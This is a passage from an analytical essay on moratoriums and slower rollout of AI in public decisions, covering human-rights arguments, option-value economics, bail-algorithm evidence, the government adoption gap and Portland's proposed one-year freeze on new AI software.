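A moratorium would only postpone the problem unless people used the time to work on it. Kulveit and colleagues would use it to strengthen human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI systems that represent individuals' interests, and laws and official decisions that people can understand. They also want basic research into how a society that includes capable AI systems could keep serving people, and admit that nobody has a convincing plan.

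### Bachelet's case from human rights

The best-known call for a moratorium on deployment came in September 2021 from Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She wanted to stop the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, whether or not competition or irreversible dependence is involved. According to Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies*, she wanted the moratorium to last at least until adequate safeguards existed. She also wanted a ban on any application that can't comply with international human rights law.

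Bachelet argued that AI already helped determine who received public services and who got a job, but states and companies had rushed to use it without properly checking its effects on people's rights. Checking takes time, and people suffer the harm in the meantime. UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) quotes her principle that "the higher the risk for human rights, the stricter the legal requirements". Her office's accompanying report, *The right to privacy in the digital age* (OHCHR, 2021), covers profiling and automated decisions by states and businesses. According to a summary on the legal-news site JD Supra, the proposed moratorium included remote biometric recognition in public places, such as live facial recognition.

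Her office's report stressed that a state keeps its human rights duties when it buys technology from a company. In Britain, South Wales Police used facial-recognition software whose manufacturer refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details that would have allowed others to test it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful, partly because the force had not met its duty to consider whether its policies might discriminate. The court said that the manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but that the police could not delegate their duty.

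This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the institution. A police force that can't show that its software treats people lawfully should stop using it, even if stopping is easy and no other force has the same software. But withdrawing a system can also harm people's rights, for example if claimants then wait months for money they need. Someone must also decide which risks are serious. An agency could try to escape a moratorium by arguing that its system is not the principal basis for a decision, as American agencies have done to avoid the "high-impact" label.

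### What each version would stop

These proposals differ in what they would stop and in what would bring the restrictions to an end.

| Proposal | What it would stop or limit | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelet's 2021 call | Sale and use of AI that seriously endangers human rights | When adequate safeguards exist; uses that can't comply with human rights law stay banned |
| Marcus | Widespread rollout of generative AI in safety-critical fields | When it follows rules much more reliably |
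| Hartzog and Silbey | Particular practices, such as facial-recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data | No end proposed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI autonomy in certain fields, and AI ownership of assets | No date, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps |

Hartzog and Silbey's reasoning seems to support a ban more than a pause. If AI damages institutions by working as designed, a two-year pause won't help unless the design changes. They criticize the "current design" of AI, which could justify a moratorium until developers build something different. But they also say that AI would substantially harm institutions even in its best uses. Their proposed prohibitions are much narrower than their criticism and would leave most AI in courts and universities in place.

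The proposals differ in which of the earlier examples they would cover. The benefits agency's fraud score could fall under Bachelet's moratorium because it affects people's access to public services. Marcus's pause wouldn't cover it, because a statistical score isn't generative AI, but would cover a language model that ranked alerts for an air-defence unit. The model that drafts routine court orders might fall outside both proposals, though Hartzog and Silbey would consider it a system that erodes the rule of law.

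## When is it better to wait before adopting something that is hard to undo?

An institution that waits before adopting an AI system keeps its choice open but gives up any benefits the system would have brought in the meantime. Economists worked out how to weigh one against the other while studying land development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined the development of wilderness, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

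If planners leave the forest standing, they can still build the road next year, but once they build it they can't get the forest back, even if they later learn that people valued it more than anyone had thought. Henry showed that planners who compare only expected benefits choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The benefits of that option must also make up for losing the chance to act on new information. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same rule to companies and concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

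### A two-year example

Suppose an AI system would bring an office a benefit of 10 this year. Next year it would either bring another 10 or cause a loss of 40. The office puts the chance of the loss at 30%, and at the end of this year it will learn which outcome to expect, even if it hasn't used the system.

If the office can drop the system for free, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17. Waiting is worth 7, because the office loses this year's benefit and gains nothing in return. If it can never drop the system, adopting now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = 5, and waiting is still worth 7.

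An office that forgot it could learn by waiting would still adopt the irreversible system, since 5 is better than nothing. The option value here is 7, which is what the office gains by being able to decide next year, once it knows the answer. But a positive option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If this year's benefit were 15, adopting would be worth 10 and the office should go ahead, although the option value would still be 7. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) traces a dispute among economists to confusion between the option value, which can't be negative, and the overall advantage of waiting, which can be.

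Most systems fall between these extremes, because an institution can drop them at some exit cost, c. Adopting is then worth 17 − 0.3c, since the office pays c only if the system proves harmful. This equals the value of waiting when c is about 33. The office should adopt if leaving would cost less than that and wait if it would cost more. (Above 40, it would do better to put up with the harm than to leave.)

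In this example, waiting makes sense only if the exit cost c is more than three times the first year's benefit, so a merely inconvenient exit isn't enough to justify a halt. The few withdrawals on record are little help in estimating c for a system without substitutes. The exit cost also changes over time. An office that could leave for 5 in the first month might have to pay 60 after dismissing its caseworkers, so it may be right to adopt the system but keep the caseworkers.

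Using an exit cost also avoids an argument over what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can go back in time. A claimant who went without money in March has suffered that loss even if the office drops the system in April. It is more useful to ask how much it would cost to prevent further losses.

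### When only use reveals the harm

Now suppose that the office can discover the harm only by using the system. If it waits, it will know no more next year than it does now. Adopting then would lose 5 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5), so the office will decline again. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and adopting now is better even though the office can never drop the system.

Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, also argues that if people can learn about a genetically modified organism's effects only by releasing it, the usual reason for caution can disappear. Fisher and Hanemann accept this logic but doubt that it applies often. A company has to drill to learn whether there is oil off the coast of California, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

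Both kinds of uncertainty arise with AI. An office can measure a model's errors on old files, but it has to let caseworkers use the model to find out how they respond to it.

Fisher and Hanemann add that it matters how much development people need in order to learn. If a little is enough, a limited trial may be best. Suppose the office tries the system on a tenth of its cases and can never remove it from that tenth. The trial brings 1 this year. Next year the office extends the system to every case if it proves good, or suffers a tenth of the loss if it proves harmful. The trial is worth

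1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 6.8,

compared with 5 for full adoption and 0 for waiting. If the trial is small enough for the office to end it for free, it is worth 8. That is more than waiting would be worth even if the harm came to light by itself.

This calculation assumes that a trial on a tenth of the cases is certain to reveal the harm. If the trial has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing it, a year with no sign of harm lowers the estimated chance of harm from 30% to 28%. That risk would still be too high for the office to extend the system, and the irreversible trial would be worth 0.5, much less than full adoption.

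Small trials are better for finding common mistakes than rare ones. A trial that handles 10,000 cases a year would take 30 years to reach the 300,000 cases needed to check for a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 cases.

### The case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply option value to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. A single planner decides for every sector and cares only about the expected total payoff.

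The planner learns simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In the main numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the new technology once

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the cost of being stuck with it,

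where μ is the current chance that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set η at one half, so at the start the yearly risk of getting stuck is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. In the least dangerous sector, the damage would cancel out everything the new technology produced, and the sector would lose all the future output of the old one. At the interest and growth rates in the example, that output is worth 50 times a year's production. Since 0.5% of 50 years' production is a quarter of a year's, even this sector should wait until the new technology is 25% better than the old.

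The best path starts slowly because, at first, the new technology is no better than the old and the chance of disaster is at its highest. As the gain grows and a disaster comes to seem less likely, adoption spreads from the safest sectors to the most dangerous and usually speeds up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth delays full adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging, and because a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

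These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They depend partly on assuming that the two technologies start out equally good. If an AI system already does a low-risk job 50% better than the old method, the sector's best choice under the same formula is to adopt it at once.

Without intervention, companies adopt new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media platforms but disastrous for democracy. A tax on using the technology can correct this if each sector pays according to the damage it would impose on others. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but can't change which sectors adopt first.

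They also consider a simpler rule, which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a certain date and leaves the rest free to choose. They prove that some version of this rule always improves on doing nothing. It amounts to a moratorium by sector, and would apply to an air-defence unit long before it applied to a translation tool. The regulator has to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but not the exact damage in each.

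### The case for learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a society that banned the technology everywhere would learn about its dangers as quickly as one that used it everywhere. They defend this simplification on the grounds that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology spreads. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the conclusions depend on this assumption. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology.

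Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year but, if the technology is harmful, also does 50 of damage a year from the first year. With a 30% chance of harm, the expected result is a loss of 5 a year, so a planner who couldn't learn anything would refuse. But if the planner can drop the technology without loss, full adoption means an expected loss of 5 this year, after which the planner knows whether the technology is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it is harmless and brings a gain of 10 next year, which is worth 7. Adopting therefore has an expected gain of 2 over the two years, so the chance to learn is a reason to adopt sooner.

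If nobody can undo adoption, the best first-year level depends on how likely the planner initially thinks harm is. At a 15% chance of harm, the planner would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn from use, but the chance to learn lowers the best first-year level to about 71%. At 22%, the planner would otherwise refuse to adopt, but the chance to learn raises the best level to about 44%. A first year without harm then lowers the estimated chance of harm to about 14%, which is low enough to justify full adoption. These percentages ignore discounting and come from numbers chosen to match the earlier example, but Gans derives the general result that learning by use leads optimistic planners to adopt more slowly and some pessimistic ones to adopt sooner.

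Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, but thinks they work less well where people change their behaviour in response to a technology. A school can test whether a chatbot gives correct answers, but a short test won't show whether students lose motivation over several years. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments, rather than a pause or adopting everything at once, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

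His argument is strongest for harms that become visible through use. The benefits agency that opens only the files its fraud score selects could use the score for ten years without learning about the frauds it misses. The planner in the model also drops a harmful technology as soon as the harm is known, which the Australian government failed to do with Robodebt. An institution that adopts a system to learn from it needs to decide beforehand what it will measure and who can stop it.

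### A limit on speed

People usually learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where a company decides how far to expand a technology that it can't scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. The paper proves that a cap on how far the technology can spread in each period gives society the best guarantee in the worst case, provided the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

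The regulator caps adoption at the level it would choose with the information it has, and lets the company go more slowly. If a company holds back even though it is keener on the technology than society is, it must have a good reason, and that reason applies even more strongly to society. For an office, the cap might be a tenth of cases in the first year and, if appeals reveal nothing alarming, half in the second. A moratorium is a cap of zero, which makes sense while the regulator can learn a lot by waiting or while even a small trial could do serious harm.

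Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. But that outcome is only weak evidence about whether a pause was a good idea. In the two-year example, adopting the irreversible system turns out well seven times out of ten, yet waiting is still the better choice.

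### What the models leave out

All these models add up gains and losses regardless of whom they affect. If taxpayers receive the 10 and a few thousand wrongly refused claimants bear the 40, many people would give the loss extra weight. Counting the loss double reduces the value of irreversible adoption from 5 to −7. The office should then refuse the system even if adopting it were the only way to learn about the harm.

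They also assume a single decision-maker, or a regulator with authority over everyone who matters. A bank that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an army that waits could lose far more. If the bank expects to lose 3 in this way, the value of waiting falls from 7 to 4 and irreversible adoption becomes the better choice.

The probabilities are an even greater difficulty. With a chance of harm p, irreversible adoption is worth 20 − 50p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so adopting is better only if p is below 25%. An office that can only narrow the chance of harm to between 20% and 30% can't use the calculation to decide. Acemoglu and Lensman chose their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about such values.

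Most of these models assume that people can adopt the technology later at no extra cost, but a halt can also be hard to undo. The office might sign a ten-year contract for its old software, or a legislature might never get round to lifting a ban. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that when a decision may be irreversible in both directions, it can be right to do either more or less at the start. In the two-year example, a 29% chance that the halt continues even after the system has proved good reduces the value of waiting from 7 to 5, which is the same as the value of adopting a system that the office can never remove.

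## What is the argument against halting deployment?

If an institution may not use AI for a decision, a person will usually make it instead. Opponents of a halt argue that people often make worse decisions than the systems they would replace. They also expect a halt to have major drawbacks, achieve little and perhaps never end. Some of their objections apply even to a narrow halt, while others apply only to a general one, which would cover most institutions and most uses of AI.

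### Noisy judges

Researchers have compared people with algorithms most closely in bail decisions. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that in American criminal justice, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge treats cases differently from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this inconsistency "noise". It does harm even when judges are right on average. If two identical defendants should each pay $1,000, but one judge demands $500 and another $1,500, the average is correct but both amounts are wrong.

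Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that algorithms can remove this noise, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. He also argues that they may reduce bias. The point about noise holds for a fraud score but is weaker for a language model, which can answer the same question differently each time.

Judges may also be less erratic than this suggests. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, who found that simple decision trees with only a few cues could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, as they often would be if a judge demanded bail from everyone with an out-of-town address.

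The best-known evidence that an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model on past bail cases to predict which defendants would miss court or commit a new crime. Of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%. Among those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and police rearrested 62.7%.

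Stricter judges seemed to pick their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from these very risky people. Suppose a strict judge jails 100 more defendants than a lenient colleague. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that choosing by predicted risk could have prevented the same amount of crime by jailing only about 48 more. Jailing 100 more chosen that way would have reduced crime by about 76% more than the strict judge did.

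### What judges did with the scores

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated what would have happened if courts had followed the model. Later researchers studied courts where judges actually saw risk scores, and the estimated gains mostly disappeared. The randomised trial in Wisconsin found no significant improvement. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In simulations, strict adherence would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened the sentences of young offenders, whom some judges may have been sparing on purpose.

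The gains could have disappeared because judges overruled good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this explanation in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to separate skill from strictness. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores instead.

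On average, judges' decisions to overrule the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. In a survey, the 10% who did better than the algorithm gave much more weight to information it didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

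In Wisconsin, by contrast, the formula alone would have done worse than the judge. The two findings are compatible. Many of the Wisconsin formula's errors came from its severity, and Angelova and colleagues removed differences in severity by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can therefore rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them.

These results are a problem for opponents of a halt. Where judges have kept the final say, risk scores have had little effect, so a court would lose little by giving them up. To get the larger gains, the court would have to let the algorithm decide. It would then lose the good overrides its best judges make and have no one to step in when a defendant's record contains an error. Some people also think a decision is more legitimate when it is made by a person who considers the individual case, regardless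 of accuracy.

A court without AI also has better options than a judge's unaided instinct. *Man and Machine* reports that most risk tools in use rely on old statistical methods, and that evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better is mixed. Six of these tools, all designed for pretrial decisions, had a 64 to 73 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen person who went on to offend or miss court as riskier than one who didn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

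Kentucky used such a tool in 2011. It had twelve yes-or-no questions, and a clerk could add up the points by hand. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a prior felony conviction added one. A halt could remove machine learning from courts and leave a scoring tool like this in place.

Kentucky's experience also suggests that policy deserves some of the credit given to algorithms. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on a law that recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate risk score. Before the law, 90% of cases fell into those categories, but judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them. Afterwards, such releases rose by 50% among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk and did not change among those just above it. The law did not change the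 scores themselves, and Albright thinks it made judges more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame if someone they released committed a crime. A legislature could make a similar recommendation for, say, all first-time shoplifters without any score.

Supporters of a halt still have to show that AI's mistakes are more frequent, more harmful or harder to correct than those of whoever would decide instead.

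### The benefits a halt gives up

For some uses, the benefits of AI are fairly well measured. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the share of procedures in which less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI than before. At a hospital with similar staff and 5,000 procedures a year, the software would help doctors find such polyps in another 380 patients annually. During a two-year halt, they would miss such polyps in 760 more patients.

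Some of those polyps would never have become cancer, and the trial had no control group, so the software may not have caused all of the improvement. A halt would also have left the experienced endoscopists' patients no worse off on this measure.

The loss to public services from a halt is harder to estimate. Brookings counted thousands of uses of AI in American federal agencies, but the count doesn't show whether claimants got better or faster decisions. The bail studies are unusual in measuring outcomes, and they suggest a benefit mainly if judges were to follow the algorithm more closely than they do now.

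Supporters of a halt can answer this objection by exempting uses backed by good trial evidence. The exemption would also give hospitals and agencies a reason to run proper trials. The exemption works only if the halt permits those trials.

Lawmakers would probably underestimate the losses from a halt, because the people harmed may not know it. A patient whose doctor missed a polyp that software would have caught has no idea that anything went wrong, whereas a claimant wrongly refused by an AI system can complain to a newspaper.

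### The adoption gap

A state that avoids AI may find it harder to supervise companies that use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob argued that the American government was falling behind the private sector. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. She expects such gaps to grow, because organisations that use AI well earn money and gain experience that help them use the next system. Companies could then lobby more effectively and take important actions that regulators neither see nor understand.

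Suppose a financial regulator can check 10,000 loan decisions a year. If AI lets lenders increase their decisions from one million a year to five million, the share checked falls from 1% to 0.2%. The regulator can still estimate the overall error rate about as precisely, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size. If 4% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 10,000 will usually put the rate within 0.4 percentage points of the truth in either case. But the sample would include only about two decisions from a small lender that makes 1,000 a year, down from about ten, so the regulator could easily miss that lender's misconduct. Software that searched all five million decisions for suspicious patterns might find it.

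Vaintrob also fears that a government that waits will eventually adopt AI in a rush. Hackers might break into its systems, or an agency might fail to prevent an attack because it worked too slowly, and ministers would then demand modernisation within months. Agencies would skip tests and accept whatever terms suppliers offered. By then there might be fewer suppliers, and the systems would be more capable and so more dangerous to deploy untested. An agency that started early could learn from small mistakes.

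One reader of her paper argued that officials who depend on AI will be reluctant to restrict it because doing so would make their own work harder. The reader suggested that governments would be less likely to ban Microsoft Office if it turned out to be dangerous, because they use it for everything. The reader also thought that governments lack the will to regulate AI more than they lack the competence, and noted that the paper offers no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid adoption.

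She replied that regulation requires both will and competence. In her view, companies will have more influence over a government that has no expertise of its own or buys from a single supplier. Another reader made a similar point about Office, saying that a government that uses the software probably understands its strengths and faults better than one that doesn't use it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives each side some support. The department was willing to expel a supplier it relied on, but it immediately turned to other AI companies.

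American agencies have adopted AI quickly since the paper appeared in April 2025, which makes its central worry look less urgent. They have been much slower to hire people who can judge what they are buying, and an agency with many chatbots but no experts is poorly placed to supervise anyone. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the federal government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

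A government could close that gap during a halt. Vaintrob recommends hiring technical staff, repairing government data and building places where agencies can test AI safely, none of which requires an agency to let AI influence a benefit claim. A halt would do the damage she fears if it also stopped regulators from using AI to examine companies, or kept officials from trying it on low-risk work. She is equally critical of blanket efforts to speed up adoption, which can override important safety measures, and broad restrictions, which can block useful and fairly safe applications.

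### Rivals and staff who carry on

A halt would restrict only those who comply with it. Opponents of a long pause in AI development compare this problem to tax havens, which survive even though governments generally agree that they should not exist, because each one gains by undercutting everyone else. Countries that kept using AI might likewise attract business from countries that stopped.

The comparison fits armies well, because a government cannot inspect how a hostile army chooses its targets. It fits lenders less well, because a government can require every lender that serves its residents, including foreign ones, to follow the same rules. Another risk of government AI adoption, listed by Vaintrob, is that other countries may see it as a threat and speed up their own.

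If a government exempted its armed forces from a halt for this reason, but not its courts, auditors and civilian regulators, the military would move further ahead of the institutions that are supposed to restrain it. According to Vaintrob, the Defense Department already accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts.

Staff may also ignore a halt. Many people can open a chatbot on their own phone, and managers often call unapproved use at work "shadow AI". Earlier examples suggest that some people would evade a ban on chatbots. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI after being told not to, some Italians probably got round the 2023 block on ChatGPT, and Pentagon staff reportedly kept using Claude after the deadline. None of these cases measures how common shadow AI is in ordinary offices.

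Hidden use can be worse than approved use. If 30 of an office's 100 caseworkers secretly use a chatbot to decide their cases, the office keeps no record of the chatbot's advice, so a claimant cannot challenge it. The claimant's medical history may also end up on a company's servers without a contract to protect it. The office can also become dependent on a tool it hasn't approved. If the 30 caseworkers each decide 1,300 cases a year instead of 1,000, the office decides 109,000. If managers make that the new target, the office will miss it by 9,000 cases a year once somebody blocks the chatbot.

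A halt on larger systems is easier to enforce. Caseworkers can't run the agency's fraud-scoring system on their phones, because it needs the agency's data and computers. Evasion is therefore a serious objection to halting all use of language models, but a minor one to halting systems that score, rank or decide cases automatically. An agency could reduce evasion further by offering its staff an approved chatbot for low-risk tasks and keeping records of what they ask it.

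### Temporary halts that stay

Germany shut down its older nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. The shutdown became part of a plan to close every German reactor, and the last ones closed in 2023. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, in part because regulators could keep adding requirements.

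One opponent of a long pause in AI development used these examples in 2023 to argue that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. He put the chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10% to 50%. He expects extensions to be the default because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, particularly if it might conceal its intentions. Companies would also keep improving their computers during the pause, so AI could advance abruptly once the pause ended, and that prospect would make governments more reluctant to end it.

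Germany is a weaker precedent than it looks because it had already legislated in 2002 to leave nuclear power. The government had postponed the closures only the year before Fukushima, so the three-month suspension helped revive an existing plan. High construction costs and cheap gas also held back American nuclear power. Some temporary halts do end. Scientists who stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, soon resumed them under safety rules.

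Extending a halt is the right response if a government stops using a system for two years and finds that it is as harmful as people feared. The danger is that the halt continues even when the evidence favors deployment, because officials find it safer to wait or because staff and suppliers of older software benefit from the halt. In the earlier two-year example, a 29% chance of this was enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

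A halt to deployment has an important advantage over a pause in development: the condition for ending it can be much more specific. If the law sets a maximum rate of fatal mistakes, a hospital can work out how many test cases it needs to run on its AI system, and it knows when it has finished. If the law instead requires proof of safety, the halt could last as long as anyone wants, because a hospital cannot show that a system is safe in every respect.

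Companies would keep building better models while institutions waited, so the jump in capability when the halt ended could still be a problem. An agency that stopped using AI for five years might go straight from paper files to a system far more capable than anything its staff had used. Using the new system on only a small share of cases at first would reduce that risk.

### Delay without care

Supporters of a slower pace often say that people would use the time to act more carefully. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, replies that they never explain how. He believes that American government is becoming less competent, and that delaying AI development by five or ten years would therefore leave the problem to people less able to solve it. He would rather improve institutions directly, so that they are ready whenever a difficult technology arrives.

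His evidence for the decline is mainly his own ranking of American administrations, which many readers would dispute. He also argues, without relying on that ranking, that institutions sometimes improve and sometimes get worse, so an arbitrary delay may move a decision to a worse moment as easily as to a better one.

If the US federal government, for example, had halted new AI systems in January 2025 so that its agencies could learn to test them, large staff cuts would have begun a few weeks later. Many of the AI specialists it had recently hired were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many left, but the agencies might well have ended the year less able to test AI than they began it. Australia's government likewise had about three years of public criticism in which to reconsider Robodebt, but continued it.

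For some decisions, though, supporters can describe exactly how a delay would help. In the office from the earlier examples, wrongful refusals come to light when claimants win their appeals, perhaps a year after the decision. Suppose the office tries its software on a tenth of its cases and the government halts any expansion. A six-month halt would end before the first appeals were decided, so the office would learn almost nothing about wrongful refusals. With an 18-month halt, it could compare appeals from the first six months of the trial with those from its ordinary cases. The longer halt helps only if somebody has the job of comparing them and the power to cancel the expansion.

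### Narrow halts

The objections based on lost medical benefits, the adoption gap and foreign competition are strong against a halt on all AI in consequential decisions, but they have almost no force against a narrow halt, such as a two-year freeze on new systems that refuse benefits automatically. Under this freeze, the government would allow trials, leave installed systems alone, and let officials use AI for everything else. Hospitals would keep their endoscopy software, regulators could search for misconduct with AI, and no rival army would gain an advantage. Shadow AI would also be a minor problem, since an employee's private chatbot cannot issue an official refusal.

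The comparison with human decisions still matters. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of honest claimants and the new system would wrongly refuse 4%, a freeze affecting 100,000 honest claims a year would cause 4,000 additional wrongful refusals over two years. Supporters would have to show that the freeze prevents something worse. A 10% chance that a hidden fault would wrongly refuse 50,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected refusals, which would narrowly justify the freeze, but a 5% chance amounts to 2,500, which would not.

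The freeze could also outlast its purpose, or end without anyone having learned anything. Covering fewer systems doesn't remove either risk, because both depend on whether the government runs a trial during the two years, has staff to evaluate it, and has agreed on what result would end the freeze.

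## What would a moratorium have to specify, and which have been tried?

A moratorium has to specify which systems and decisions it covers, whether it stops existing uses or only new ones, and how it treats free tools and contract renewals. It also needs exemptions, a date or condition for ending the halt, and someone to check that institutions comply. Under a two-year freeze on new systems that refuse benefits automatically, for example, an agency could argue that its system only recommends refusals, since a clerk signs each one, or that a major update to its installed software isn't a new system.

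### Defining what to halt

A moratorium can cover a technology or a kind of decision. Portland Public Schools, in Oregon, chose a technology when it paused generative AI in June 2026. According to Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS*, the board defined generative AI as AI that generates text, code, images or other content in response to prompts. That definition covers a chatbot that drafts letters to parents but not a statistical model that predicts which pupils will drop out, even though the model could affect a pupil far more.

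A moratorium on AI in general might still miss systems like Robodebt, since few people would call its income averaging AI. A moratorium on all software that contributes to a decision would also halt the use of spreadsheets, and perhaps Kentucky's twelve-question bail checklist if the clerk added up the points on a computer.

The City of Boise (2026), in Idaho, classifies AI uses by the decisions they affect. A use is high-risk if it helps to "approve, deny, prioritize, or significantly change access to" city services, permits, benefits or enforcement, if it supports decisions on hiring or dismissal, or if it makes decisions with little or no meaningful human review. Boise requires extra safeguards for these uses rather than halting them, but a moratorium could borrow the wording. The word "prioritize" would cover the fraud score used to choose which 300 files investigators open, which might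 fall outside the American federal government's phrase, "the principal basis" for an outcome.

Another proposal, to halt AI that affects people's liberty in criminal justice, would need similarly careful drafting. The halt would clearly cover bail scores, but less clearly software that transcribes police interviews, even though a wrong word in a transcript could help to convict someone. The drafters could limit the halt to systems that assess or identify a person, and accept that some transcription errors will go uncorrected.

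A moratorium would also have to specify how it treats AI that few people think of as AI. The State of Oregon (2026) lists predictive text in word processors, route changes in map apps and web search results as basic features in its AI policy. If a moratorium didn't exempt these, most offices would be in breach as soon as it took effect.

### Portland's proposed freeze

Jamie Dunphy, the president of Portland's city council, proposed a broader halt in autumn 2026. His proposed Chapter 34.20 of the city code would stop the city from adopting new AI software for about a year. The council was due to discuss it on 2 December, according to OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026). Dunphy said the city needed a year "to get our house in order" and that he was not rejecting the technology.

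Dunphy wants to use the year to get a new Data and Privacy Office running and write rules on AI into city law. Portland created the office to reduce the risks from data brokers, uncontrolled sharing of personal information and its use in language models. In late November the office still had no director. In a statement published by Z100 Portland as *Portland City Council To Consider AI Pause* (2026), Dunphy said that the office could not yet review technology contracts, and that his staff had spent a year asking about the city's internal review process and found its safeguards unsatisfactory.

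Portland's proposed freeze would let the city keep using its present AI systems but not expand them. Dunphy's example was a police pilot that searches suspects' phones and online profiles for images of child sexual abuse. According to The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026), he said the police could continue the pilot but could not connect the software to the internet or use it to investigate shoplifting. To enforce that limit, someone has to record what each system does on the day the freeze begins, or a bureau can claim that a new use is an existing one.

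The freeze would also cover free programs, according to 610 KONA's *Portland Eyes New Limits on Data Centers, Information Tech- AI- Growth*, a radio station's summary of Axios reporting. This is sensible, because a freeze that applied only to purchases above a certain price would miss offers like the federal government's one-dollar licences.

The treatment of renewals may matter most. 610 KONA reports that the city would honour existing contracts but not renew them. OPB describes a narrower rule, under which the city could not renew its AI pilots unless the council granted a specific exemption. Under either version, a freeze on new systems would also gradually end the use of some existing ones, without anyone ordering them switched off. Suppose a city has 30 three-year AI contracts that expire at an even rate. Ten would come up for renewal during a one-year freeze. If the council exempted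 four of them, the city would lose six systems, a fifth of the total.

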